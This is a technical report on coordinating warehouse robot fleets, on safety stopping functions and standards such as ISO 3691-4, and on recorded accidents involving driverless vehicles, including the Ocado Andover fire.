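Central path planning works out the routes of many robots together, including when each robot reaches each point. Robots can then follow one another closely without reserving a whole aisle. The plan depends on this timing, so one late robot can invalidate it. Some planners add a time margin at every crossing, but a 20-second margin helps little when a robot pauses for 120 seconds, and a 120-second margin would leave much of the floor unused.

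A precedence graph keeps the order in which robots pass each shared spot but drops the clock times. Each node is an action, such as "robot 2 drives through the crossing", and an arrow from one action to another means the second may start only after the first finishes. If robot 1 is late, robot 2 waits instead of hitting it. As long as the arrows don't form a circle, some action can always go ahead, so the robots can't deadlock.

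A fixed order still passes on delays, as the waits of 100, 80 and 60 seconds show. Newer versions can therefore reverse an arrow if neither robot has started its part. If robot 1 is stuck well short of the crossing, the software can send robot 2 through first, and robots 3 and 4 keep to their schedule. The software must make sure the reversal doesn't create a circle elsewhere.

### SCALE, a method that changes the order as it goes

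Cao's method, SCALE, combines central planning with a precedence graph of this switchable kind. Each planning round has four steps:

1. The software checks a limited number of steps on the paths it has planned but not yet released, and searches for circles of waiting. Robots in the same circle form a group, together with any idle robot in their way.
2. Every robot outside these groups gets its own path, which avoids head-on traffic first and general congestion second.
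3. A solver plans the paths of each group jointly, and sends idle robots to a nearby spot where they block nobody.
4. The software builds the precedence graph, reverses orders where this lowers the expected total finishing time, and releases the next few steps to the robots.

In one of Cao's examples, a small shelf-carrying robot may enter an intersection only after a forklift has left it completely. If the forklift is running late and neither has started its approach, SCALE can let the small robot go first.

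Checking whether robots' bodies overlap takes a lot of computing, so SCALE converts each movement into a list of occupied map points, which a computer can compare quickly. Cao tested this on 10,000 conflicts involving 2 to 20 robots, giving the solver half a second for each. It solved 90% of them, compared with 23.2% when it used exact geometric checks.

Another test included disturbances during driving. Each planning round had a 1% chance of losing a status update, each robot start had a 0.5% chance of a five-second delay, and each task a robot took on had a 2% chance of a person holding it up for 120 seconds. Changing the order cut the average time for the whole group to finish from 396 to 297 seconds with 20 robots, and from 793 to 648 seconds with 50. An older method that also reverses orders only cut the time to 756 seconds with 50 robots, and made more than twice as many reversals.

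The largest test simulated three days in a real industrial layout, with the same disturbances. The fleet had 120 forklifts, 30 mobile manipulators and 150 shelf-carrying robots, and 80 new tasks arrived every minute. Cao compared SCALE with two industrial methods, CAEH and GNGW. CAEH uses a layered map and resolves conflicts locally. In GNGW, robots reserve clusters of neighbouring points and give way to one another.

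| | SCALE | CAEH | GNGW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per minute | Mostly 40 to 55 | About 30 to 35 | Peak of about 35, near zero at 42 hours |
| Average wait before a robot starts its task | 28 seconds | 51 seconds | 69 seconds |
| Outcome | Finished all tasks | Needed several interventions | Finished less than 40% of tasks |

The disturbances were fairly mild. At 50 tasks a minute, with a 2% chance per task that a person causes a pause, about one robot pauses each minute. Each pause lasts two minutes, so people are holding up only about two of the 300 robots at any time. Every pause also ends by itself, whereas a robot that breaks down in a plant may be stopped for hours.

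The workload can't have stayed at 80 tasks a minute for all three days, either. That would make 345,600 tasks, and SCALE could have completed only about 233,000 even at its peak rate of 54 a minute. Since it finished every task it was given, the flow of new tasks must have slowed or stopped well before the end.

### Why one method collapsed after 30 hours

GNGW's throughput began to collapse after about 30 hours and was close to zero at 42. Cao attributes this to deadlocks that accumulated because the robots couldn't resolve them by giving way locally.

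Jams start gradually and end in a complete stop, probably because a robot can only give way if there is a free spot next to it. Robots in an unresolved deadlock block others, which queue behind them and fill the spots needed for recovery, while new tasks keep sending more robots into the area. The fleet can probably keep working despite the first few jams, but each one makes the next harder to clear.

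CAEH also got stuck, but interventions cleared its conflicts and it maintained its throughput. Cao mentions no interventions for GNGW. Regular interventions might have kept GNGW running, if operators had time to deal with the jams. Cao also developed SCALE and ran the comparison, so someone else needs to confirm the exact size of SCALE's lead.

A one-day test would have missed the collapse. Many tests are much shorter, and some avoid these conditions on purpose. *GRAND* (2025), which presents a method for assigning tasks to robots, leaves out extreme congestion that could cause deadlocks, on the grounds that the results would mainly reflect the path planner. That is reasonable for comparing assignment methods, but a plant has to run the assignment method and the path planner together.

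### What SCALE's proof assumes

Cao proves that robots under SCALE neither collide nor deadlock. The proof starts from a workable set of paths in which every action has a rank. Every arrow in the precedence graph runs from an earlier action to a later one, so the arrows can't form a cycle. The software reverses an arrow only if all the start and finish times remain consistent, so reversals can't create a cycle either.

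The proof assumes that a solution exists and that the solver finds it. In the planning test, the solver missed the half-second limit in 10% of cases. When that happens, SCALE splits the group, plans fewer steps ahead, allows more time and tries again. This may well work in most cases, but the proof doesn't guarantee a plan in time. If there is no plan, the robots finish their released paths and wait.

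It also assumes that every action eventually finishes. If a forklift breaks down in the crossing, every robot due to cross after it waits until somebody removes the forklift. The aisle is then blocked, although this isn't strictly a deadlock because the arrows form no circle. The graph also leaves out people, dropped pallets and manually driven trucks, so the proof rules out only jams caused by the robots' own plans.

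Cao then ran SCALE for three days on 100 real robots in a warehouse with long main corridors, dense intersections and 274 storage locations. The robots completed about 30,000 tasks, or roughly 100 per robot per day, and Cao reports no collisions or deadlocks. This is the strongest live evidence for any method in this section. No rival method ran at the site, though, so the comparison with CAEH and GNGW rests on the simulation.

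### Reinforcement learning against deadlocks

Programs can also learn to handle traffic through reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive rewards or penalties, and adjust their choices. Müller trained such programs in small simulated warehouses with four robots. Each robot perceived only the five-by-five cells around it and could move one cell or wait. It earned half a point the first time it reached its goal and a full point whenever all four robots were at their goals, and it lost a point for each collision.

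Müller compared two learning methods, PPO and IMPALA, with two classical planners. Conflict-based search (CBS) computes complete collision-free paths in advance, while MA-A* decides step by step with a rule of thumb. Each of the four methods had one minute to bring all four robots to their goals. In a simple block layout, MA-A* succeeded every time, PPO in 96% of cases, IMPALA in 90% and CBS in 83%. In a layout with dead ends, PPO succeeded every time and IMPALA in 88% of cases, while CBS fell to 33% and MA-A* to 23%.

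The learned programs coped much better with dead ends, where a robot may have to back out to let another leave. However, they often took longer routes, and the test used only four robots. The comparison also left out the fast planners that handle hundreds of robots in milliseconds, so it doesn't show that a plant would gain by replacing one of those planners with a learned program.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *RDE*, found that learned programs also often get into deadlocks among the dense, regular obstacles of a warehouse. Their remedy switches each robot between three ways of driving. A robot with no others in view follows a precomputed map of distances to its goal, one with others nearby uses the learned program, and a stuck one makes random permitted moves. This significantly improved the results, again in simulation.

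### What Amazon's DeepFleet predicts

Amazon's DeepFleet models learn to predict traffic from records of robots' positions, goals and interactions in the company's warehouses. *DeepFleet* (2025) compares four versions, using seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that were set aside for testing. Each model predicted the next 60 seconds, and researchers compared its predictions with what the robots had done.

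| Model | What it predicts | Training data in robot-hours | Error in position | Error in congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot's next action, from its surroundings | About 5 million | 8.68 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot's next action, from its recent history and the whole floor | About 700,000 | 16.11 m | 9.6% |
| Graph-floor | Actions and states, with the floor as a graph | About 2 million | 10.75 m | 14.2% |
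| Image-floor | The next state of the floor, treated as an image | About 3 million | 25.02 m | 186.6% |

Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose because of other robots:

(t_total − t_free) / t_total

Here t_total is the actual travel time and t_free is the time the same trips would take if robots could pass through one another. If trips take 100 seconds and would take 80 without interference, the delay is 20%. The robot-centric model's 3.4% error is relative to that figure, so the model would predict a delay of about 19.3% or 20.7%.

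The same model's predicted paths were off by almost nine metres on average, even after the researchers had aligned them in time as well as possible. It predicts congestion on the floor over the next minute much more reliably than a particular robot's position. The congestion forecast may be enough for rerouting traffic.

These tests used recorded data, and the models controlled no robots. At launch, Amazon said DeepFleet would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* instead describes the 10% as a gain in efficiency. The article describes DeepFleet as already able to help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, but later presents congestion forecasts as the initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal. The *DeepFleet* paper reports no live trial that would support either version of the figure.

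### Language models as programmers of the planner

According to earlier work cited by Tang and colleagues, language models do badly when they plan the robots' paths themselves. Tang and colleagues instead use the models to rewrite the code of a conventional planner for one particular warehouse. The planner then runs without the language model.

The simulated site had 100 robots. In six separate runs, models from the Claude and GPT families changed the planner's code, tested it and submitted it for scoring on task sequences they couldn't see. Each run allowed 100 scored attempts. The best versions completed 22% to 60% more tasks than the original planner, and the gains held on 20 further sequences.

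Three of the runs identified the one-way-in, one-way-out corridors as the bottleneck and arrived at similar rules, which an engineer can read and check. One rule gives priority to robots leaving a corridor, so those entering have to back out. The other makes the planner less likely to send a robot to a spot behind an occupied part of a corridor.

Part of the gain came from more computing, which reached over 100 times the original amount in one case. The gains also shrank when 80% of tasks were outbound instead of half. The Claude versions then kept an advantage of only 3% to 10%, and both GPT versions did 6% worse than the original. Human review found a fault that the scores had not revealed. One version could spend 880 milliseconds on trial runs and then up to another second on its main search, although the two together were supposed to take no more than one second.

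A separate part of the simulator checked every move for collisions, so bad code could slow the fleet but not make robots collide. Tang and colleagues have not yet tested any of the new versions on physical robots.

### Random, too complex to foresee, or surprising

People who call a fleet unpredictable may mean that its behavior is random, too complex for an operator to foresee, or surprising to someone on the floor. These don't always occur together. A line-guided robot that stops at random is still simple to understand, and a robot that follows its program exactly may startle a worker who expected it to wait.

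Some randomness comes from outside the software, such as lost messages and people in the way. Cao included both in the tests using assumed probabilities, so the results don't show how often either happens in a plant. The software can also add a little randomness. Gao and colleagues' escape moves are random by design. When Tang and colleagues scored the unchanged planner six times on the same tasks, its throughput varied from 1.198 to 1.249 tasks per time step. The planner searches for up to a second, and how far it gets depends on what else the computer is doing.

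There is better evidence that the behavior of large fleets is too complex to predict. According to Amazon Science, Amazon can't practicably simulate a couple of thousand robots faster than real time, even though it knows exactly which algorithms they run. *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (2026), by researchers at Amazon Robotics, adds that no formula links the settings of such a system to its throughput, so engineers have to test settings in computationally intensive simulations. For example, a setting that makes more robots carry obstructing shelves away, instead of shuffling them on the spot, might cause congestion only later.

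None of these studies asked operators to predict a jam, so the conclusion about operators is an inference, though a fairly safe one, since an operator has less information and less time than the software. GNGW would have been a hard case for anyone, because its throughput looked normal for more than a day. Still, a jam that is too complex to foresee can be explained. The language models found the corridor bottleneck by examining traffic records, and DeepFleet's best model forecast the overall delay well.

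The traffic studies don't measure whether robots surprise floor workers. *CARVS* (2026) plans traffic for warehouses where people pick items among the robots, but its model leaves out collisions with people. The paper's reasons are that the robots reliably detect and avoid people, and that workers can step through the gap between a robot and the shelves. Even if that is right, a worker may not know which way a robot is about to turn.

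Better traffic control could surprise workers more often. A worker who has learned that the forklift always goes first at a crossing will be wrong when SCALE reverses the order. In interviews at Volvo's truck plant, drivers said they couldn't tell what state the robots were in. The sample was small, but the interviews are more relevant to this problem than any throughput figure.

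## What stops a robot before it hits someone?

Traffic software mostly plans around other robots and relies on each robot to stop for people. Stopping for a person is a safety function, meaning that its failure would raise the risk of injury, so engineers build and check it to a stated reliability. On most mobile robots it runs on separate hardware, which works without orders, routes or a network connection.

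### From the scanner to the brakes

IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, divides a safety function into three parts. A sensor detects something, a logic unit processes the signal, and an actuator switches the machine.

On a forklift, the sensor is usually a laser scanner. It sweeps a beam in a flat plane a little above the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. The engineer who sets up the robot decides how far the scanner's protective field extends. ISO 3691-4, the main international safety standard for driverless trucks, calls such a device a "virtual bumper" (ISO, 2023). It can have several detection zones, so an outer zone might slow the robot and an inner one stop it.

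If anything enters the inner zone, the scanner switches off its signal to the safety controller, a small computer used only for safety functions. The controller then cuts power to the drive, and the brakes engage. A severed cable also interrupts the signal, so the robot stops instead of driving on without the scanner. Many robots, including Volvo's, also have a pressure-sensitive bumper.

The scanner only measures distances, so the robot stops for a dropped pallet just as it does for a person. Stopping for objects takes some time, but the safety controller doesn't have to recognise people, which is much harder than measuring distances.

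### How far a forklift travels before it stops

The protective field has to be at least as long as the distance the robot needs to stop:

s = v × t + v² / (2 × a) + m

Here v is the speed, t is the time between detection and the start of braking, a is the braking rate, and m is a margin. Cao's forklift drives at up to 1.6 metres per second and brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared. If the scanner, controller and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the margin is the 0.3 metres that Cao's planner puts around the forklift, the forklift needs 0.48 + 1.60 + 0.30 = 2.38 metres.

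The same calculation for the other robots in Cao's fleet, with the same assumed response time, gives shorter distances:

| Robot | Top speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Margin | Total | Added by a two-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift | 1.6 m/s | 0.48 m | 1.60 m | 0.30 m | 2.38 m | 3.2 m |
| Shelf-carrying robot | 1.3 m/s | 0.39 m | 0.94 m | 0.15 m | 1.48 m | 2.6 m |
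| Mobile manipulator | 1.0 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.71 m | 0.20 m | 1.21 m | 2.0 m |

The last column applies if a remote data centre sends the brake command, with an assumed round trip of two seconds. The forklift then needs 5.58 metres in total to stop.

Two seconds is slow, and a good local network might need only 50 milliseconds, which would add eight centimetres. The robot should still control its own stop, because the protective field has to allow for the longest possible delay, and that delay has no upper limit if a network message can fail to arrive.

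The field also has to change with speed. At 0.8 metres per second, the forklift needs a field of only 0.94 metres, and a 2.38-metre field would stop it for every rack it approached. The safety controller therefore switches between stored fields, which makes the speed measurement part of the safety function.

Downhill slopes lengthen the braking distance. On a ramp that falls three centimetres per metre, gravity reduces the robot's deceleration from 0.8 to about 0.5 metres per second squared if the brakes can't press any harder. The braking distance grows from 1.6 to about 2.5 metres.

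Even a long enough field doesn't protect someone who enters it too close to the forklift. If a worker steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead, the forklift travels almost half a metre before it begins to brake, and it hits the worker at about 1.3 metres per second.

### Protective stops and emergency stops

A device such as the scanner or the bumper triggers a protective stop, while a person triggers an emergency stop, normally by pressing a red button on the robot. The button is a backup, because if a bystander takes 1.5 seconds (an assumed figure) to notice the danger and reach the button, the forklift travels 2.4 metres before it starts to brake.

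A robot may be able to drive on by itself after a protective stop once the path is clear, which ISO calls an automatic restart, but somebody has to reset it after an emergency stop. If a technician stops a forklift by stepping in front of it and then crouches beside a rear wheel, they may be outside the protective field, and the forklift could start again. Pressing the emergency stop button would prevent this.

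A pause command from the operator's screen travels as an ordinary VDA 5050 message. Nobody has verified that this route meets a stated level of reliability, so the command is neither kind of stop.

### What a performance level promises

Safety equipment can also fail, and a performance level limits how often. ISO 13849-1 defines five levels, from a to e (the strictest). Each covers a range of average probabilities per hour of a dangerous failure, which is one that stops the safety function from working. At level a, the probability is between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, according to IDEC, a maker of safety switches. Level d is a hundred times stricter, at between one in ten million and one in a million.

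Engineers choose the required performance level based on how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could get out of the way. For mobile robots, ISO 3691-4 requires at least level d for detecting people and for controlling the brakes.

These rates are low for one robot, but the failures add up across a fleet. If 190 robots, about as many as BMW has in Regensburg, each run for 6,000 hours a year, together they run for 1.14 million hours. At the worst rate allowed under level d, slightly more than one robot a year would lose its ability to stop for people. At the best rate, one would lose it about every nine years. Injuries from this cause should be much rarer, because the fault hurts someone only if they are in the robot's way before anyone notices it.

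The level applies to the whole chain, and the failure rates of its parts add up. Suppose the scanner, the controller and the brakes each have a rate of four in ten million per hour. Each part alone would qualify for level d, but their combined rate is 1.2 in a million per hour, which qualifies only for level c. Intertek's *A Robust Safety Case Depends on Correctly Aligning ISO 3691-4, ISO 12100* (2026) describes confusing certified parts with a compliant machine as one of the most significant risks in such projects. Intertek sells such assessments, but the arithmetic supports its warning.

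Designers often use two parallel channels, so that one can stop the robot if the other fails. But dirt, overheating or a short circuit could disable both at once. Under ISO 13849-1, countermeasures against such failures earn points, and two-channel designs need at least 65 out of 100.

The hourly figure covers random hardware failures. Software errors are in the system from the start, so developers have to prevent or contain them in how they write and test the code. IFA also points out that a safety function reduces risk only if its designers defined it correctly. For example, a level d scanner whose beam passes above a person lying on the floor hasn't failed in the sense of the standard.

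### What ISO 3691-4 covers

ISO 3691-4 applies to driverless industrial trucks, whether their makers call them AGVs or AMRs. The 2020 edition listed 27 safety functions with a minimum performance level for each, according to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles*. The parking brake control requires only level b, and steering has no required level.

The older European standard, EN 1525, only required the sensors to generate a signal that let the brakes stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before any rigid part of it or its load touches a stationary person, so testers have to assess the scanner and brakes together. According to TÜV Rheinland, the standard does not cover people who walk towards the truck or step sideways into its path, such as a worker who steps out from behind a rack.

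The forklift can hit even a person in plain view if they keep walking towards it. It needs 2.3 seconds to react and stop. At an assumed 1.4 metres per second, the person covers 3.2 metres in that time, so the field would have to be about 5.6 metres long for the forklift to have stopped by the time they met.

ISO 3691-4 also sets requirements for the site. It distinguishes ordinary operating zones from hazard zones, such as places where robots transfer loads, and from enclosed zones, which admit only authorised people or no one. The standard counts the area swept by a tug's trailers as part of the tug's path but sets no safety requirements for the trailers themselves, so a plant with tugger trains has to assess the trailers separately.

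Makers must also carry out a general risk assessment under ISO 12100 for hazards that ISO 3691-4 doesn't address. Intertek's examples include steep or slippery floors, awkward loads and interactions among several vehicles. A robot that meets every minimum listed in ISO 3691-4 may therefore still need a higher performance level or an extra safety function at a particular site.

ISO is revising the standard and opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft on 17 June 2026 (ISO, 2026). The public comment period in Germany ended on 9 September. The 2023 edition remains current until ISO publishes the new one.

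BSI's *BS EN ISO 3691-4* sets out the draft's scope, which is narrower in some ways that affect fleets. The draft excludes hazards from "self-evolving behaviour or logic", such as artificial intelligence. It also excludes protection against corruption, which presumably means tampering with software and data. The "supervisory function" is excluded too, presumably meaning the link through which a person monitors and commands the robot from a distance. A buyer can't assume that a truck built to the new edition will be safe in these respects, so somebody has to assess them under other standards.

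### R15.08 and the revised ISO 10218

According to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, the American R15.08 series has separate parts for robot makers and for the integrators who adapt robots to a site. Part 1, for makers, dates from 2020 and was reaffirmed in 2026 without technical changes. Part 2, for integrators, dates from 2023 and includes fleets that operate as one system. A maker might show that each of two robots stops correctly on its own, but under Part 2 the integrator also has to consider what happens when one stops in front of the other, or when both together block an exit.

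Part 3, which the Association for Advancing Automation published on 23 April 2026 (A3, 2026), covers the user's duties. It deals with risk assessment and with changes to the robots and the "current operating environment". For example, if a plant moves a rack and turns an open crossing into a blind corner, the earlier risk assessment no longer fits, even though the robots haven't changed.

ISO 10218 covers industrial robot arms. The 2025 revision has one part for the robot and another for its application and work cell. According to ANSI, the revision sorts robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements, adds a maximum-force test for Class I, and includes cybersecurity where it affects safety. It also incorporates the requirements for robots that work close to people.

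The American version, R15.06-2025, adds a third part for users because ISO standards don't address user requirements, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*. This gap matters for mobile robots because the user decides where people walk, what the robots carry and how often the layout changes. The law where a company operates determines how far any of these standards binds it.

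### Where the scanner misses people

A scanner near the floor can detect a worker's ankles but not the part of a load that sticks out above them. Cao's forklift is 0.96 metres wide when empty and 1.20 metres when loaded, so the load projects 12 centimetres on each side. A protective field that fits the empty forklift doesn't cover those strips. If a long load also sticks out half a metre in front, the field has to start at the end of the load, and the scanner has to cover 2.88 metres from the front of the forklift. The controller can switch to a larger field when the forklift picks up a load, if it has reliable information about the load's size. Sensors mounted higher can detect what the low scanner misses.

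A scanner whose beam runs 20 centimetres above the floor (an assumed height) could pass over the outstretched arm or leg of someone lying on the floor, and a worker who has collapsed can't move out of the way. A lower beam would help, but it would also hit ramps and uneven patches of floor and stop the robot unnecessarily.

At a blind corner, the robot has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. If Cao's forklift sees only one metre ahead, the stopping formula gives a maximum speed of about 0.85 metres per second, roughly half its top speed. This limit is enough only if the person is already standing in view, because the forklift could still hit someone who walks around the corner when it is too close to stop.

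Loading stations are harder still, because a forklift setting down a pallet has to drive right up to a rack or conveyor, which would trigger its protective field. The controller therefore mutes the field, ignoring the scanner for a short stretch. In one of the cases TÜV Rheinland reproduces, where more than half a metre is free ahead and on both sides, the robot may then drive at no more than 0.3 metres per second. The site must also mark the floor or provide extra warnings.

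At that speed, the forklift can stop within about six centimetres, but only if something triggers the brakes, which a muted scanner won't do. The low speed gives people time to move away into the free space. A pallet left there removes part of this protection without causing a fault on the robot.

### Arms on moving bases

A mobile manipulator can hit someone with its base or its arm. By the calculation above, Cao's manipulator needs a field of 1.21 metres. Assuming its arm reaches 0.8 metres beyond the base, the field has to extend to about two metres. Makers can avoid the larger field by locking the arm folded while the robot drives, but the robot then can't prepare for a pick on the way.

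When the base is parked and the arm is moving, the arm may be at head height, above the plane of the scanner. The robot then needs a different protective field and perhaps different sensors. Sudden braking with a heavy part at the end of an outstretched arm could also tip the base.

The standards divide the machine in much the same way. BSI notes that ISO 10218 covers the arm but not the risks of mobility, while ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks. R15.08 is currently the most direct guide because it treats a moving base with an arm as its own type of robot. ISO has a working draft, ISO 26058-1, for industrial mobile robots that are neither trucks nor self-balancing. A second part on integrating them is to follow.

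### Humanoids that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power to a two-legged humanoid can make it fall, because its motors constantly correct its posture to keep it balanced, whereas a forklift that loses power stays where it is. A falling robot 1.7 metres tall (an assumed height) can hit a person 1.7 metres away. The top of a rigid pole of that height would reach the floor at about seven metres per second. A robot that folds at the knees and hips would probably land more slowly, but still much faster than a forklift drives.

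Safety engineers distinguish three ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, which suits the forklift. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A humanoid could use that time to crouch or sit down, although it would need a clear spot and perhaps a second or two. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest but leaves the motors powered. The humanoid stays upright, but only while its battery, motors and balance software work. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so a humanoid that stands still under power doesn't meet the requirement.

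None of these is safe in every case. If a humanoid has trapped someone's hand, crouching could make the injury worse. Collapsing could hurt a colleague if the robot is carrying a heavy box past them. Engineers will probably have to combine a controlled way of lowering the robot with rules on how close people may come, and show that a fault in the balance system doesn't also disable the stop.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to address this. Its committee draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable when the power is off. The number of legs doesn't matter, so the standard would also apply to a robot that balances on two wheels. The draft of ISO 3691-4, by contrast, covers only trucks that remain stable without power. The public summary of ISO 25785-1 describes which robots and hazards the standard covers, but not how a robot has to stop.

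Part 1 of the standard covers the robot itself, and Part 2 will cover its use in a plant. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by working group member Novanta, gives a start date of July 2025 and a three-year timeline. On that schedule, the standard would appear in mid-2028, several months after GXO and Apptronik plan their first deployment. Early users will have to rely on their own risk assessments, and their simplest measure is to keep people out of the robots' reach.

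### Cameras and vests that detect people centrally

A ceiling camera can see what a rack hides from a robot's scanner. Nokia's *Commanding robots from the edge* describes a multi-vendor prototype in Chennai that combines data from site cameras, radio positioning and the robots' sensors on a local server. This lets robots detect what is around a corner, and the system reroutes traffic when people gather at a workstation.

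The extra distance can make up for a slow network. If a camera detects someone behind a blind corner while Cao's forklift is still eight metres away, the forklift needs only 5.58 metres to stop, even with a two-second delay. Its own scanner might not detect the person until they were a metre apart. Cameras could also detect a person lying on the floor beneath the beam of a low scanner.

Nokia says the system also made operations safer, but gives no figures for near misses or injuries. The claim is plausible because robots that avoid crowds have fewer chances to hit anyone, but the trial doesn't show how often the cameras missed a person.

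Central detection works only where the cameras have a clear view. A raised load or a newly stacked row of pallets can hide a person from the overhead cameras, and a network fault can cut off warnings to many robots at once.

Certification depends on what the plant uses the cameras for. If the forklift always slows to 0.85 metres per second at the blind corner, camera warnings are extra protection, and missing one leaves the forklift no less safe than it would be without cameras. If managers want it to take the corner at full speed whenever the cameras show the way is clear, the cameras, network, server and recognition software become part of the safety function, and the whole chain has to reach the required performance level. ISO 3691-4 doesn't rule out a central component, since ISO counts traffic control as part of a driverless truck system. But it would be hard to show that image recognition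 on a shared server has a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours.

Wearable devices remove the need to recognise people in images. Amazon's Robotic Tech Vest, which looks like a utility belt with braces, was in use at more than 25 sites by early 2019, according to Fox News' *Amazon workers get high-tech belts to keep them safe among warehouse robots* (2019). At one Californian warehouse, 25 to 30 people per shift wear it. Amazon says a worker who needs to pick up a fallen item activates an access path on the vest before walking out among the robots, which then slow down or choose another route.

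The vest has the longer reach of a central system, and its signal is clearer than a camera's because the worker announces the visit in advance. But it protects people only if they wear it charged and switched on. A contractor who climbs over a barrier without one doesn't appear in the system.

Brad Porter, then a vice president at Amazon Robotics, told TechCrunch that Amazon's robotic systems use training, physical barriers, process controls and onboard safety systems as well as the vest. The vest works alongside the robots' own obstacle detection, so a robot that misses the vest's radio signal can still stop for a worker in front of it.

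## What accidents and injuries have been recorded?

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, publishes abstracts of accidents it has investigated. It also publishes the reports that employers must file when a worker suffers an amputation, loses an eye or is admitted to hospital. Several of these records involve driverless vehicles. Most are two or three sentences long, which is enough to describe how a person got hurt but seldom enough to explain why the vehicle moved.

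### Vehicles that hit or crushed people

On 24 May 2019, a woman was labelling pallets beside a driverless vehicle. The vehicle's software had excluded the area where she stood, but somebody had changed it to mark the area as "free". The vehicle set down a pallet of tile there and pinned her against another pallet, dislocating and fracturing her hip. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* reproduces OSHA's abstract of the accident (no. 116785.015).

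The vehicle probably did what its software allowed, so checking the map change against where people worked might have prevented the injury. The abstract doesn't identify who made the change or whether it was in the vehicle's own software or a central system, and it doesn't mention the scanner. This is a guess, but the vehicle may not have been using its scanner while it set down the pallet, as is the case with forklifts at loading stations.

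A coworker tried to press the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, "but it failed". It's unclear whether the button didn't work or the coworker didn't manage to press it. The cause could be poor maintenance, a faulty circuit, or a button placed where people can't reach it in time.

On 12 June 2021, an employee was working on a driverless vehicle when another one drove its forks into his leg and broke it. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* lists this as OSHA accident 138450.015. An employer's report in RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview* appears to describe the same accident, since the date and events match. It gives the location as a Silgan Dispensing plant in Grandview, Missouri, and adds that the vehicle under repair had stalled.

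An orchestration system can keep other robots away from a stalled one. Neither record shows whether the plant had such a system or, if it did, whether anyone had told it that a person was at the stalled vehicle. The accident therefore illustrates a hazard that central coordination could reduce, but it doesn't prove that coordination failed.

Manual control can also cause vehicles to collide. In March 2019, an employee at a Menard site in Wisconsin was manually operating a driverless vehicle when it swung around and hit another one. The other vehicle pinned and broke the employee's leg, according to RecallCheck.

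At least one worker has died because a vehicle restarted by itself after a protective stop. On 9 December 2015, a dock coordinator at a water bottling plant in Washington State heard the alarm of a driverless forklift that had detected an obstruction. Investigators think he bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensor's field, to remove a piece of plastic. Once the plastic was gone, they believe, the forklift resumed work and the forks came down and crushed him (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019, *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*).

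The maker's instructions required an emergency stop before anyone removed an obstruction. Signs on the forklift warned workers not to stand under the raised forks, according to eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018). The investigators recommended written procedures, training and spot checks. These measures might well help, but they rely on people remembering to press the emergency stop button when the machine has already stopped.

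In an earlier death, in 2012, an employee was found pinned between a laser-guided vehicle and a metal rack at a Kraft warehouse in Granite City, Illinois. MHL News reported that he was responsible for overseeing the site's driverless vehicles. Its article *Fate's Often our Cruelest Teacher* (2012) quotes an OSHA spokesman as saying, "We have not had this type of event before." The spokesman found only three earlier citations involving such vehicles, two of them at the same site.

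In four of these five cases, the injured person's job involved operating, repairing, clearing or overseeing the vehicles. Five cases are not a representative sample, but the pattern is plausible because these jobs bring people close to vehicles that have stopped or are behaving abnormally.

### A restart with a worker still inside

A death in South Korea in September 2026 involved fixed equipment, so it is relevant to restart procedures but not to fleet coordination. Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the food company Ottogi, was testing the stacking of export goods on pallets at a plant it runs in Goseong when the palletising machine developed a fault. Staff stopped the machine, dealt with the fault and told the workers to leave the area.

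The people who restarted the robot did not notice that a contractor's employee in his forties was still inside, arranging products on a pallet. The machine crushed his upper body on 21 September, and he died four days later, according to the Korean news report *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026). Police and the labour ministry were still investigating when the report appeared.

A similar but less severe accident happened at a Dal-Tile plant in Oklahoma in June 2021. An employee entered a palletiser to straighten boxes of tile, and the equipment restarted and punctured the employee's leg, according to RecallCheck. In Goseong, staff had at least told everyone to leave, but that doesn't confirm that the area is empty. The same is true when a technician may be inside a fenced area full of mobile robots.

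### Fires in areas closed to people

The British online grocer Ocado keeps people away from its robots, which drive on top of storage grids. The two grids at its warehouse in Andover were each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and six metres high, and were "not designed for human access", according to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *OCADO FIRE CONTRIBUTORY FACTORS* (2019). This layout makes it hard for a robot to hit anyone, but it also kept firefighters from reaching the warehouse's worst fire.

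At 1:41 a.m. on 5 February 2019, electrical arcing set fire to the plastic lid of a robot charging at Ocado's Andover warehouse, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. The automatic detection system missed the fire, and an engineer only saw it at 2:15. Staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff switched them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. Staff called the fire service about an hour after the fire started.

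The fire burned for four days and destroyed the building, despite the efforts of several hundred firefighters and support staff. Nearby residents had to leave their homes. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *OCADO FIRE FEBRUARY 2019* (2019) concludes that, given how the fire had developed, the crews could not have saved the building. Ocado put the cost at £100 million and planned to cut 400 jobs, according to the BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*.

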